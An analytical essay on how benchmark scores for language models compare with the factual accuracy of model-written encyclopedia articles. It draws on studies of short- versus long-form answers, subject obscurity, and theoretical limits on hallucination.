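Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly since then. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy. In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, the best result on both measures. The difference between the two numbers implies that the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 ÷ 21), which is how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

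Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%. A small model can't store nearly as many facts as a large one, so a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The model may instead be declining to answer many of the questions.

OpenAI's models have also improved, from a worse starting point. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by four points, so the new model wasn't just declining more questions that the old one would have answered correctly.

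These results matter for the comparison with articles because scores on a hard test can rise quickly. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 79% in about a year, even though the later questions were harder on average. GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025. If someone repeated LLMpedia's audit with a current flagship model, both the articles and the test scores would probably improve, though not necessarily by the same amount.

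### The gap for GPT-5-mini

The next table compares the true rate of GPT-5-mini's articles on Wikipedia-covered subjects, 68.4%, with its score on each test. The MMLU row uses the flagship models' scores instead.

| Test | Score | True rate of articles, compared with the test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (flagship models) | above 90% | more than 21 points lower |
| MMLU-Pro, medium effort | 82.8% | 14.4 points lower |
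| MMLU-Pro, minimal effort | 77.5% | 9.1 points lower |
| MMLU-Pro, minimal effort, corrected for guessing | 75.0% | 6.6 points lower |
| GPQA Diamond, minimal effort | 68.7% | 0.3 points lower |
| SimpleQA | 22% | 46 points higher |
| SimpleQA Verified, default effort | 17.3% | 51.1 points higher |
| FACTS Parametric | 16.0% | 52.4 points higher |
| Humanity's Last Exam, minimal effort | 5% | 63 points higher |

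The gap between article accuracy and test scores shrinks from more than 21 points to about nine when the comparison uses the same model at the same effort and a test in the style of MMLU. Correcting for guessing brings it below seven. On tests that require the model to write a short factual answer from memory, which is closer to what it does in an article, the gap reverses and becomes much larger.

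Saeed and Razniewski conclude that "benchmarks overstate long-form reliability". That is true of MMLU and, by a smaller margin, of MMLU-Pro, but not of SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric or Humanity's Last Exam, the last of which they name alongside MMLU as an example of the tests they criticise.

An examiner can give a model almost any score by choosing easier or harder questions. These low scores are artificial in that the examiners deliberately picked questions that models fail, but MMLU's high scores also depend on the choice of questions. Students gathered MMLU's questions, and nothing about how they did so makes the average difficulty the natural one. No single test can therefore establish that benchmarks in general overstate or understate anything.

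The two kinds of score also have different denominators. A test score is the share of the examiner's questions that the model answers correctly, while an article's score is the share of the model's own claims that are true. Suppose a model knows only ten of the fifty facts in Wikipedia's article on a village. If it writes an article using only those ten, 100% of its claims are true. If an examiner asks about all fifty, it scores 20%.

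This helps to explain the contrast between GPT-5-mini's articles and its attempts at hard questions. About half its attempts on FACTS Parametric were wrong, but Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of the claims in the model's articles. OpenAI's own checks of longer answers found similarly few errors. With high reasoning effort and no search, GPT-5-mini got 3.5% of its claims wrong in biographies based on FActScore's questions, and about 1% wrong in answers to LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed explanations. OpenAI used o3 to check the claims, a much stronger model than LLMpedia's checker, and let it browse the web. So the low false rate in LLMpedia is probably not just a product of its checker, although a checker that only marks clear contradictions will miss some mistakes.

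The gap also depends on which subjects the articles cover, and a different sample can reverse it even when the comparison uses only multiple-choice tests. On a sample of subjects that all three of LLMpedia's models selected for articles, GPT-5-mini's true rate was 88.6%. That is within two points of the 90% on MMLU and 11 points above the model's own score on MMLU-Pro at minimal effort.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

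To find out whether a model is less accurate when writing an article than when answering questions, researchers would need to change only the format. The model and its reasoning effort are the easiest to keep the same. LLMpedia's published comparison uses different models, and most published test scores for GPT-5-mini come from runs that didn't use minimal reasoning effort.

The facts would also have to be the same. One way would be to write questions from the Wikipedia articles on the 567 covered subjects in LLMpedia's random sample, without listing possible answers or discarding questions that models find easy. Researchers could then check whether GPT-5-mini's articles state the same facts correctly, get them wrong or leave them out. Every answer could be verified because every fact would come from Wikipedia.

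Omissions would still complicate the result, because a model may leave out a fact that it doesn't know or one that it had no room for. The questions would help to tell which. Researchers could also turn the claims in an article into questions. If GPT-5-mini wrote that a school opened in 1920, they would ask it when the school opened. A different answer, or a refusal, would suggest that the date in the article was a guess.

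The option to decline is the hardest condition to match between short-answer tests and encyclopedia articles. GPT-5-mini declined more than half the questions on SimpleQA and about two thirds on FACTS Parametric, but LLMpedia's instructions require a full-length article on every subject. The model can leave out a particular fact, but it has to write something. A fair test would let it write a short article, or none, when it knows little about the subject. Otherwise, part of any gap between test scores and article accuracy would come from forcing the model to write where it would have declined to answer.

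Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that a long article reflects both what a model knows and how it composes text. As a next step, they suggest asking a model about single facts and having it write full articles on the same subjects.

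## The same facts asked in short and long form

Several research groups have run versions of this experiment, although with other models and much shorter texts than LLMpedia's articles. They ask a model for a set of facts one at a time, then ask it to cover the same facts in a single answer. The model usually gets fewer facts right in the single answer, typically by around five percentage points. But when a model can choose which facts to include, its long answers are often more accurate than its short ones.

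### Five facts, asked singly and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) introduced a test called SLAQ. It covers 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most-viewed pages in their categories and half among the least-viewed. From each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long question that asks for all five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and fixed the 77 that had problems.

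For the Punic Wars, the short questions ask when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what Hannibal crossed Italy with (elephants). The long question asks the model to discuss the wars and cover those five points.

Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both kinds of question from memory. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. It agreed with a human marker on 92% of the short answers and about 95% of the facts in the long ones. Four scores follow:

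- Short accuracy = share of facts the model gets right when asked singly
- Long accuracy = share of facts it gets right in the long answer
- Alignment = share of facts that are right in both formats or wrong in both
- Signed alignment = share right in both − share wrong in both

Two wrong answers count as aligned even if they differ. The researchers wanted to separate facts that a model hasn't learned from facts that it has learned but fails to recall in one of the formats.

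Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in each format. All but two models were more accurate in the short format. The exceptions, the smallest versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, got few facts right in either format. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model, and signed alignment ranged from −0.51 to −0.01.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call the negative signed alignment their most critical finding, because it means the models were wrong in both formats more often than they were right in both. But this follows from the low accuracy scores. Short-form accuracy plus long-form accuracy always equals one plus signed alignment, so signed alignment is negative whenever the two accuracies average less than 50%. The same models would have positive signed alignment on questions easy enough to raise that average above 50%.

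The alignment score is more useful because it limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. If 73% to 78% of the facts match, 22% to 27% don't, and short accuracy can't exceed long accuracy by more than that. The gap would be that large only if the model got every mismatched fact right in the short answer and wrong in the long one. Most mismatches do go in that direction, but the paper doesn't give an average gap. If two thirds of the mismatches did, the gap would be seven to nine percentage points.

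Even that gap might not appear in an audit of articles. SLAQ's marker counts a fact as wrong if the long answer leaves it out, whereas an audit like LLMpedia's checks only the facts that an article includes. The long-answer prompt also includes an instruction to be "clear and concise", which may make the model more likely to leave facts out.

### Later facts and runs of mistakes

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth, about five points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that each extra request adds to the load on the model and makes recall harder.

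A simpler possibility is that the later facts were harder. o3-mini wrote the five questions after reading a Wikipedia article, and these articles usually start with the best-known facts. If it worked through each article from the top, its first question would tend to be the easiest.

The short answers could show whether long-form accuracy falls because of the facts' position or their difficulty. Position would be the cause if short-answer accuracy stayed level from the first fact to the fifth while long-form accuracy fell, and difficulty would be the cause if both fell together. But the paper doesn't report short-answer accuracy by position, and it doesn't mention shuffling the questions.

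The overall scores suggest that difficulty played a part. Nothing comes before the first fact in a long answer, so a model should recall it about as well as it would in a short answer. If all five questions were equally hard, average short accuracy would be about 51%. Most models scored between 30% and 50%, so the first questions were probably easier than average. Hints in the long question may also have helped a little. In the Punic Wars example, the long question mentions a Carthaginian general, which gives away one of the two powers.

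Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of position more directly, and with a larger model, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies in two parts, the person's early life and then 200 words about their career. They varied the length of the first part and checked only the second. In the career section, 92.5% of the claims were true when 100 words came before it, and 92.3% when about 400 words did. At least for GPT-4o, coming later in a text doesn't seem to make a fact less reliable.

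SLAQ also found that right and wrong answers come in runs. When a model had just got a fact wrong, it got the next one right about 30% of the time, compared with 57% after four right answers in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, and argue that each success or mistake makes another more likely.

Runs like these would appear even if no answer affected the next. A hypothetical model might get 60% of the facts right on half of its topics and 20% on the other half. After four right answers in a row about one topic, that topic is almost certainly in the 60% half, so the chance that the fifth answer is right is close to 60%. The table compares this hypothetical model with SLAQ's results.

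| Answers just before | Next answer right in SLAQ | Next answer right for the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 24% |

The numbers are very close, although the imaginary model has no momentum. SLAQ's models may still have had some, but the runs are only weak evidence of it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They changed the facts in the first sentence of a GPT-4o biography, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from there. The true rate of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall than in the original biographies. In ordinary biographies, an unsupported fact made the next fact slightly more likely to be unsupported,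 but not the ones after it. Early mistakes may affect the small models in SLAQ more, but they have little effect on GPT-4o.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also switched off the components of four small models one at a time to see which ones their answers relied on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers relied on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. A simple classifier using only this similarity could tell the two groups of facts apart about three times in four. This could mean that a long question sometimes makes the model retrieve the same fact in a different way. But when only one answer is right, the two answers often use different words, and that alone might involve different components.

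Other evidence suggests that mistakes in long texts differ from those in short answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained detectors that use a model's internal activity to spot invented names, dates and citations. Detectors trained on long texts also worked well on short answers, but those trained on short answers did much worse on long texts.

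### The same comparison with larger models

The largest model tested in SLAQ has 12 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar experiment on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its facts come from Wikidata, a database of short structured statements about subjects such as people, companies, films, diseases and objects in space. One long question asks the model to introduce *The Godfather*, including its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. Each of those points also has its own short question.

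In both formats, the model is told to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. The main score is the share of answers that are right, excluding uncertain ones. This is similar to SimpleQA's score on attempted questions, but the models here almost never expressed uncertainty, and none did so for more than 6% of the facts it didn't know.

| Model | Short answers | Long answer | Difference |
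|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 75.3% | 11.4 points lower |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 76.9% | 7.3 points lower |
| Qwen2-72B | 68.9% | 63.2% | 5.7 points lower |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.3% | 58.0% | 5.3 points lower |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.2% | 70.2% | 5.0 points lower |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 78.6% | 73.7% | 4.9 points lower |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 points lower |
| Qwen2-7B | 47.8% | 48.7% | 0.9 points higher |

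Nine of the ten models were less accurate in the long answer than in the short one, and the average difference across all ten was 5.4 points. Model size doesn't seem to help much, since Llama-3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B but its accuracy fell by nearly as much.

Claude's reported overall gap between short and long answers is probably too large. Yang and colleagues asked each model every short question five times, and counted a fact as known if the model got it right at least once. Claude got 97.4% of its known facts right in short answers and 96.1% in long ones. It should get hardly any of the other facts right in either format, so its overall gap should be only a point or two. The two runs may have covered different mixes of facts. DeepSeek-Chat's figures are also inconsistent, though less so. GPT-4's figures are consistent, with a loss of about eight points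 on known facts and seven overall, so its result is the best guide to how a large model behaves.

### Chain-of-Verification

An older experiment found a much larger gap between long and short answers. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 65B for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. Only about 17% of the names it gave were right, but when they asked it about each person separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. In a similar example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, then correctly said she was born in Chicago.

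Length probably explains little of this 53-point difference, because the list is a harder task. The model has to start from a city and recall people born there, which is much harder than starting from a person and recalling a birthplace, as it does for the single question. Writing an article is closer to answering the single question, since the model starts from the subject and recalls facts about it.

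The paper's biography experiment is more relevant to encyclopedia articles. The model wrote a draft, wrote questions to check its facts, answered them and revised the draft. Its FActScore rose from 55.9 to 71.4 without a search engine or outside documents. The checking worked better when the model answered the questions without seeing the draft, because it couldn't copy the draft's mistakes.

The revised biographies were also shorter, averaging 12.3 facts instead of 16.6. Supported facts fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, so most of the reduction was in unsupported facts, which fell by half, from about 7.3 to 3.5. The model had therefore written many claims that it could identify as doubtful when it considered them one at a time, and it improved the biographies mostly by removing them.

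### When the model chooses the facts

In SLAQ and UNCLE, the long question specifies which facts the model has to cover. A model writing an encyclopedia article can leave out facts it doesn't know, which should make its articles more accurate than its answers to test questions.

*HalluLens* gives some idea of how large this advantage could be. Its short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, and its long-form test, LongWiki, draw on the same collection of about 45,000 Wikipedia articles. One of the 5,000 short questions is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The 250 long prompts each require at least a paragraph, on topics such as the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A checker compares the claims in the long answers with passages from Wikipedia to find the share of each model's claims that Wikipedia supports.

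| Model | Short questions declined | Right, when it answered | True rate of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 55% | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 44% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 73% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 52% | 45% |

For ten of the 13 models, the long answers were more accurate than the short ones. The three exceptions are the Llama 3.1 models, which declined between 52% and 83% of the short questions. A model that answers only the questions it is fairly sure about will score well on them. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the short questions but only 9% of the long prompts, so it was much more selective on the short questions. If declined questions count as failures, all 13 models did worse on the short questions.

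GPT-4o's long answers were 16 points more accurate than its short ones, and refusals can't explain the gap because it rarely declined in either format. But the two tests cover different facts. The researchers sorted the Wikipedia articles into ten levels of difficulty by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links. The short questions come from all ten levels, while the long prompts come only from the five easiest, because models might otherwise have declined too many of them. A short question can also ask about a very minor detail, such as the rank of the film *Honeyland* in a survey of more than 300 critics. A model writing freely about the film would be unlikely to mention its rank unless it remembered it.

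The 16 points are therefore the gain from easier subjects and the freedom to choose facts, minus whatever the model lost by writing at length. *HalluLens* can't separate these effects, but it shows that the two gains together can easily outweigh a loss of five or seven points.

The same gap between short and long answers appears in very different models. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares ordinary language models on both tests with diffusion models, which start from a blank text and fill in words over many steps instead of always writing from left to right. The diffusion model Dream-7B began as a copy of the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B. Dream-7B was right on 7% of the short questions it attempted, while 35% of the claims in its long answers had support. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 11% and 38%. Since the order of writing makes so little difference to the gap, the gap probably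 comes mainly from the questions and the choice of facts.

### Running out of reliable facts

A model can choose which facts to include in a long text, but this helps its accuracy less as the text gets longer, because the model gradually uses up the facts it knows best. Zhao and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-4o for texts of 100 to 500 words. They used 183 biographies and 140 descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Their checker compared each fact with Wikipedia and then with Google results, and counted it as an error if neither supported it.

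For the biographies, the share of facts that were supported fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the 500-word biographies had as many facts per word as the 100-word ones, about 89.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words were supported.

A model can also get a fact right in a short text and wrong in a longer one. In its 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the high court of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it gave the year as 2009, which the researchers marked as unsupported.

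To test whether GPT-4o was running out of facts, Zhao and colleagues had it write either 400 words about a person's early life or career alone, or 200 words on each. In the texts on one topic, 86.0% of claims were true, compared with 88.3% in those on two. Other pairs of topics gave similar differences, of up to 2.9 points. Since the total length was the same, the most likely explanation is that 400 words about someone's early life require more facts than the model can reliably supply.

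Suppose a model can produce 60 facts about a subject and starts with the ones it is surest of. It gets 19 of the first 20 right, 17 of the next 20 and 12 of the last 20. A short article with only the first 20 facts would be 95% accurate, and a long one with all 60 would be 80% accurate. If the format made no difference, the model would also get 80% right when asked for all 60 facts one at a time. The long article would lose the advantage of including only the facts the model is surest of, but it would be no less accurate than the short answers.

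The short article looks better only because accuracy scores ignore what it leaves out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) criticizes most factuality measures for this and proposes also scoring how many of the important facts a text includes. The short article would presumably get a lower score for coverage.

### How much of a 20-point gap this could explain

The true rate of LLMpedia's articles is just over 20 points below the flagship models' MMLU scores. Writing several facts in one answer, instead of one at a time, could account for between a quarter and a third of that gap: roughly five points based on the average in UNCLE, or about seven if GPT-5-mini's accuracy drops as much as GPT-4's.

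Accuracy might fall further in a full article, because UNCLE's long answers cover only a handful of facts and an LLMpedia article may contain around 200. But GPT-4o's career sections were no less accurate after 400 words than after 100, so accuracy doesn't obviously keep falling as the text gets longer.

Running out of facts could also lower accuracy. GPT-4o's biographies lost four points between 100 and 500 words, mostly early on, though nine in ten of their facts still had support at 500 words. If accuracy kept falling at the rate of the last 300 words, biographies of LLMpedia's average length, 885 words, would lose about two more points, for a total of six. Adding this to the five or seven points from the format gives 11 to 13, but that is too high because the six points are measured against a short text in which the model picked its best facts, rather than a test in which an examiner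 picked them.

The model's freedom to choose facts raises its accuracy, unlike the other two effects, and *HalluLens* suggests that this gain can outweigh both of them combined. LLMpedia's length and link requirements probably remove much of this advantage. The net effect on GPT-5-mini's accuracy could be a loss of several points or a gain. It's hard to be more precise because none of these experiments included GPT-5-mini.

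Most of the 20-point gap therefore probably has other causes. LLMpedia's verdicts also suggest this. In UNCLE, the loss in accuracy consists of answers that don't match a known right answer, but Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of the claims in LLMpedia's articles. If writing at length lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by five points, most of the resulting mistakes must be among the 30.5% of claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted.

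## Famous and obscure subjects

Writing at length probably explains only part of the gap between article accuracy and test scores. The choice of subjects may explain much of the rest. LLMpedia began with Vannevar Bush. When GPT-5-mini wrote about subjects one link away from him, Wikipedia supported 94% of the checked claims, compared with 56% for subjects six links away. The model, instructions and checker were the same at both distances.

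### Distance from Vannevar Bush

Besides their random sample, Saeed and Razniewski audited articles at each link distance from Bush. The rates below cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

| Links from Bush | Subjects on Wikipedia | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

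The top row is based on only ten articles, so its exact value means little. The samples at greater distances are much larger, and the 24-point drop between three links and six is too large to be due to chance.

A subject's distance from Bush, counted in links, is a rough measure of its fame. A pop star might be six links away because articles about science administrators rarely lead to pop music. But the share of subjects with a Wikipedia article drops by half between one link and six, so subjects get more obscure with distance on average.

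The size of the gap between LLMpedia's true rate and the 90% on MMLU depends partly on when Saeed and Razniewski stopped the run. Nearly all of the run's subjects are at least four links from Bush, so the random sample's true rate of 68.4% falls between the rates for three links and six. If they had stopped after three links, LLMpedia would have had about 43,000 articles, nearly all of them exactly three links from Bush. Its true rate would have been about 80%, which is ten points below the MMLU score instead of more than 21. A longer run would probably have widened the gap.

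### Subjects that all three models chose

The same thing happens when the subjects are split another way. Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each model's run. They audited 1,000 that appear on all three lists and another 1,000 from each model's own list.

| Model | True rate, shared subjects | True rate, own subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 10.0 points |
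| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 8.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 14.6 points |

A subject that three models all reach is likely to be well known. Wikipedia has an article on 99% of the shared ones, compared with about 81% of each model's own subjects.

The choice of subjects mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-5-mini scored 9.5 points higher than Llama on the shared subjects. On subjects it chose itself, GPT-5-mini scored 10 points lower than on the shared ones, which put it slightly below Llama's score on the shared subjects. Differences between models that choose their own subjects are therefore partly due to the subjects.

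Only 20,417 of the 280,494 subjects, or 7.3%, are on all three lists. Saeed and Razniewski take this as a sign that models' knowledge varies much more from one model to another than leaderboards suggest. The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the total includes every subject on any of the lists. The shared subjects make up 17% of each model's list of 120,000. The count also treats the same subject under two different names as two subjects.

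The cut-off at 120,000 also affects the overlap. By that point, Llama's run had collected nearly 500,000 subjects and DeepSeek's almost 400,000, most of which had no article yet. A model may therefore have already named a subject that is missing from its list. Even if it hadn't, it might write about the subject well when asked. The overlap measures which subjects the models mention first, not everything they know.

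### How the gap changes with the sample

The next table lists GPT-5-mini's true rate for each sample of Wikipedia-covered subjects. It includes the 86.0% from the articles on Wikipedia's most-edited titles.

| Sample | True rate | Compared with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One link from Bush | 94.0% | 4.0 points higher |
| Subjects all three models chose | 88.6% | 1.4 points lower |
| Wikipedia's most-edited titles | 86.0% | 4.0 points lower |
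| Three links from Bush | 80.3% | 9.7 points lower |
| GPT-5-mini's first 120,000 subjects | 78.6% | 11.4 points lower |
| Random sample of the full run | 68.4% | 21.6 points lower |
| Six links from Bush | 56.0% | 34.0 points lower |

The gap nearly disappears for famous subjects. This partly supports Saeed and Razniewski's argument about availability bias, because a score on famous subjects is a poor guide to how much of an article on an obscure one a reader can confirm. But it also means that the 21-point gap doesn't apply to questions about famous subjects.

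On their institute's website, Saeed and Razniewski call subjects covered by Wikipedia "familiar topics", which blurs the distinction between having an article and being well known. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, and most people have never heard of most of their subjects. About half of the subjects six links from Bush have an article there.

### Less knowledge or thinner evidence

The true rate could fall because GPT-5-mini has less knowledge of obscure subjects and fabricates more. It could also fall because Wikipedia's articles about them are shorter and confirm or contradict fewer claims.

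The verdicts alone can't distinguish these explanations. For example, one model might make ten true claims about a village, but Wikipedia's short article covers only six of them. Another model might get the same six facts right and make up four more that Wikipedia doesn't mention, including a music festival and a visit from a minor composer. Both would be rated 60% true, 0% false and 40% unverifiable, which is close to GPT-5-mini's result at six links.

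Saeed and Razniewski favour the thinner-evidence explanation. Precision barely changes with distance (97.9% at one link and 96.5% at six), so they conclude that the model isn't hallucinating more. The argument has some merit, because even a short Wikipedia article usually gives basic facts, such as where a village is or when a person was born. If GPT-5-mini often got these wrong for obscure subjects, the false rate should rise with distance, but it doesn't.

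The evidence is less reassuring about everything else in the articles. An invented village festival can't be caught by checking Wikipedia if Wikipedia has nothing about the village's festivals. Among the claims that Wikipedia does settle, mistakes may also become more common as the number of links increases. Wikipedia refutes about 0.7% of these claims at three links (0.6 ÷ 80.9) and about 1.8% at six (1.0 ÷ 57.0). These percentages rest on very few refuted claims, so the increase could be chance. In the first version of the paper, the false rate rose from 5.4% at two links to 8.8% at five or more, but the checker's rules for refuting a claim were looser in that version.

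The differences between models suggest that knowledge matters as well. Llama's score fell 14.6 points from the shared subjects to its own, while DeepSeek's fell only 8.2, although Wikipedia covers about the same share of both models' subjects. Thinner evidence alone should have lowered both scores by similar amounts. It seems more likely that Llama has less knowledge of its subjects, though they may instead be more obscure in some way that Wikipedia coverage doesn't capture.

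It is unclear how much each of the two causes contributes to the fall, but researchers could learn more from existing data.

### What would separate the explanations

One approach is to compare subjects whose Wikipedia articles are about the same length. If the true rate still falls as subjects get more obscure, short reference texts can't be the only cause.

Saeed and Razniewski don't report this comparison, but they have released enough data for others to make it. LLMpedia's public audit lists the name, link distance and verdict counts of every subject it covers, including 1,277 with a Wikipedia article. It doesn't list the length of those articles or how many people read them, but a researcher could look up both by name. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so the researcher could measure each article as it was at the time of the audit.

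Comparing only articles of equal length would hide some real differences in knowledge, because language models also learn from Wikipedia. A longer article gives the checker more text to confirm claims with, but it also gave the model more to learn from. The most useful cases would be subjects whose fame and article length don't match, such as a little-known railway station with a very long article by an enthusiast. If most of GPT-5-mini's claims about little-known subjects with long articles were unverifiable, a lack of text to check them against would be a poor explanation.

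A cleaner approach is to ask questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, so that every answer can be checked. SLAQ has suitable questions, split evenly between much-viewed and little-viewed articles. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two halves, though it would be easy to calculate from their results.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

Two early tests, PopQA (Mallen et al., 2023) and Head-to-Tail (Sun et al., 2024), found that models answered questions about popular subjects more accurately than about obscure ones. WildHallucinations (2024) examined longer texts on subjects people had asked chatbots about, and found more errors when the subject had no Wikipedia page.

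A natural interpretation is that models never learned the rarer facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether that is true. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages, recorded how often people visited each page, and tested 13 models, including GPT-5-mini. They measured two things for each fact:

- **Storage**: The model reads the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact counts as stored if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks.
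- **Recall**: The model answers four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the fact directly, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The other two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The fact counts as recalled only if the model is right more than half the time on all four.

In tests, the largest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. For leading models, storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled between 40% and 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

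Wikipedia states all of these facts, so scarce evidence can't explain the difference in recall. The difference is good independent evidence that models are less reliable on obscure subjects. But we can't use it to estimate how much less reliable GPT-5-mini's articles are, because recalling a fact in answer to four different questions is a much stricter test than writing it down once.

The different pass marks also exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall. Suppose a model passes each question for 95% of popular facts and 85% of rare ones, and its results on different questions are independent. The table shows how the two scoring rules would change this 10-point difference.

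| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a single question | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Passes at least one of two (storage) | 99.8% | 97.8% | 2 points |
| Passes all four (recall) | 81% | 52% | 29 points |

The imaginary model is equally good at both kinds of question, yet it reproduces the pattern that Calderon and colleagues found, so some of the contrast probably comes from the scoring. The scoring would have a smaller effect on real models, because they tend to get questions about the same fact right or wrong together.

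It isn't clear whether writing an article is more like the storage test or the recall test. GPT-5-mini used minimal reasoning for LLMpedia, so it had little chance to recover facts by reasoning first. But by the third paragraph about a village, the model's context contains a good deal of relevant text, much as it does in the storage test. If that text helps, a model might recall an obscure fact more easily in an article than in a short answer. However, the model wrote the text itself, and some of it may be wrong.

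### Facts that appear only once in training

A language model can't recall a fact that wasn't in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate the resulting errors by extending a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out.

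Suppose a model's training text mentions birthdays ten times. Einstein's appears five times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of three local councillors once each. Kalai and colleagues call a fact that appears exactly once a singleton. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of mentions, here 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

That rate also estimates how much is missing from the training data. The mathematician Alan Turing worked out that the share of observations seen only once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If many names have appeared just once, many more probably haven't appeared yet. So about 30% of further birthday questions from the same source would be about people whose birthdays were not in the training data. If the model always answers with a date, it will get nearly all of these wrong, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are incorrect, and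 its overall error rate will be at least about 30%.

The unavoidable errors concern the missing people. The model may give all three councillors' birthdays correctly, and the councillors matter only because counting them gives an estimate of how many other people are missing.

Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the theorem includes corrections for this. With at least 99% probability:

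error rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. *δ* measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. With 100 million birthday mentions and a singleton rate of 20%, the corrections for *W* and *N* total about two percentage points. A well-calibrated model would then get at least 18% of the questions wrong, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

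This minimum applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. An assistant can avoid the errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' favourite tests discourage this, because most of them, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the older theorem no longer guarantees any errors once the training text is large enough, and that the form without this problem needs an extra assumption about the probabilities of different facts.

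The theorem sets no minimum error rate for GPT-5-mini's articles, because the model can leave out a date it doesn't know. We also don't know the singleton rate of OpenAI's training data.

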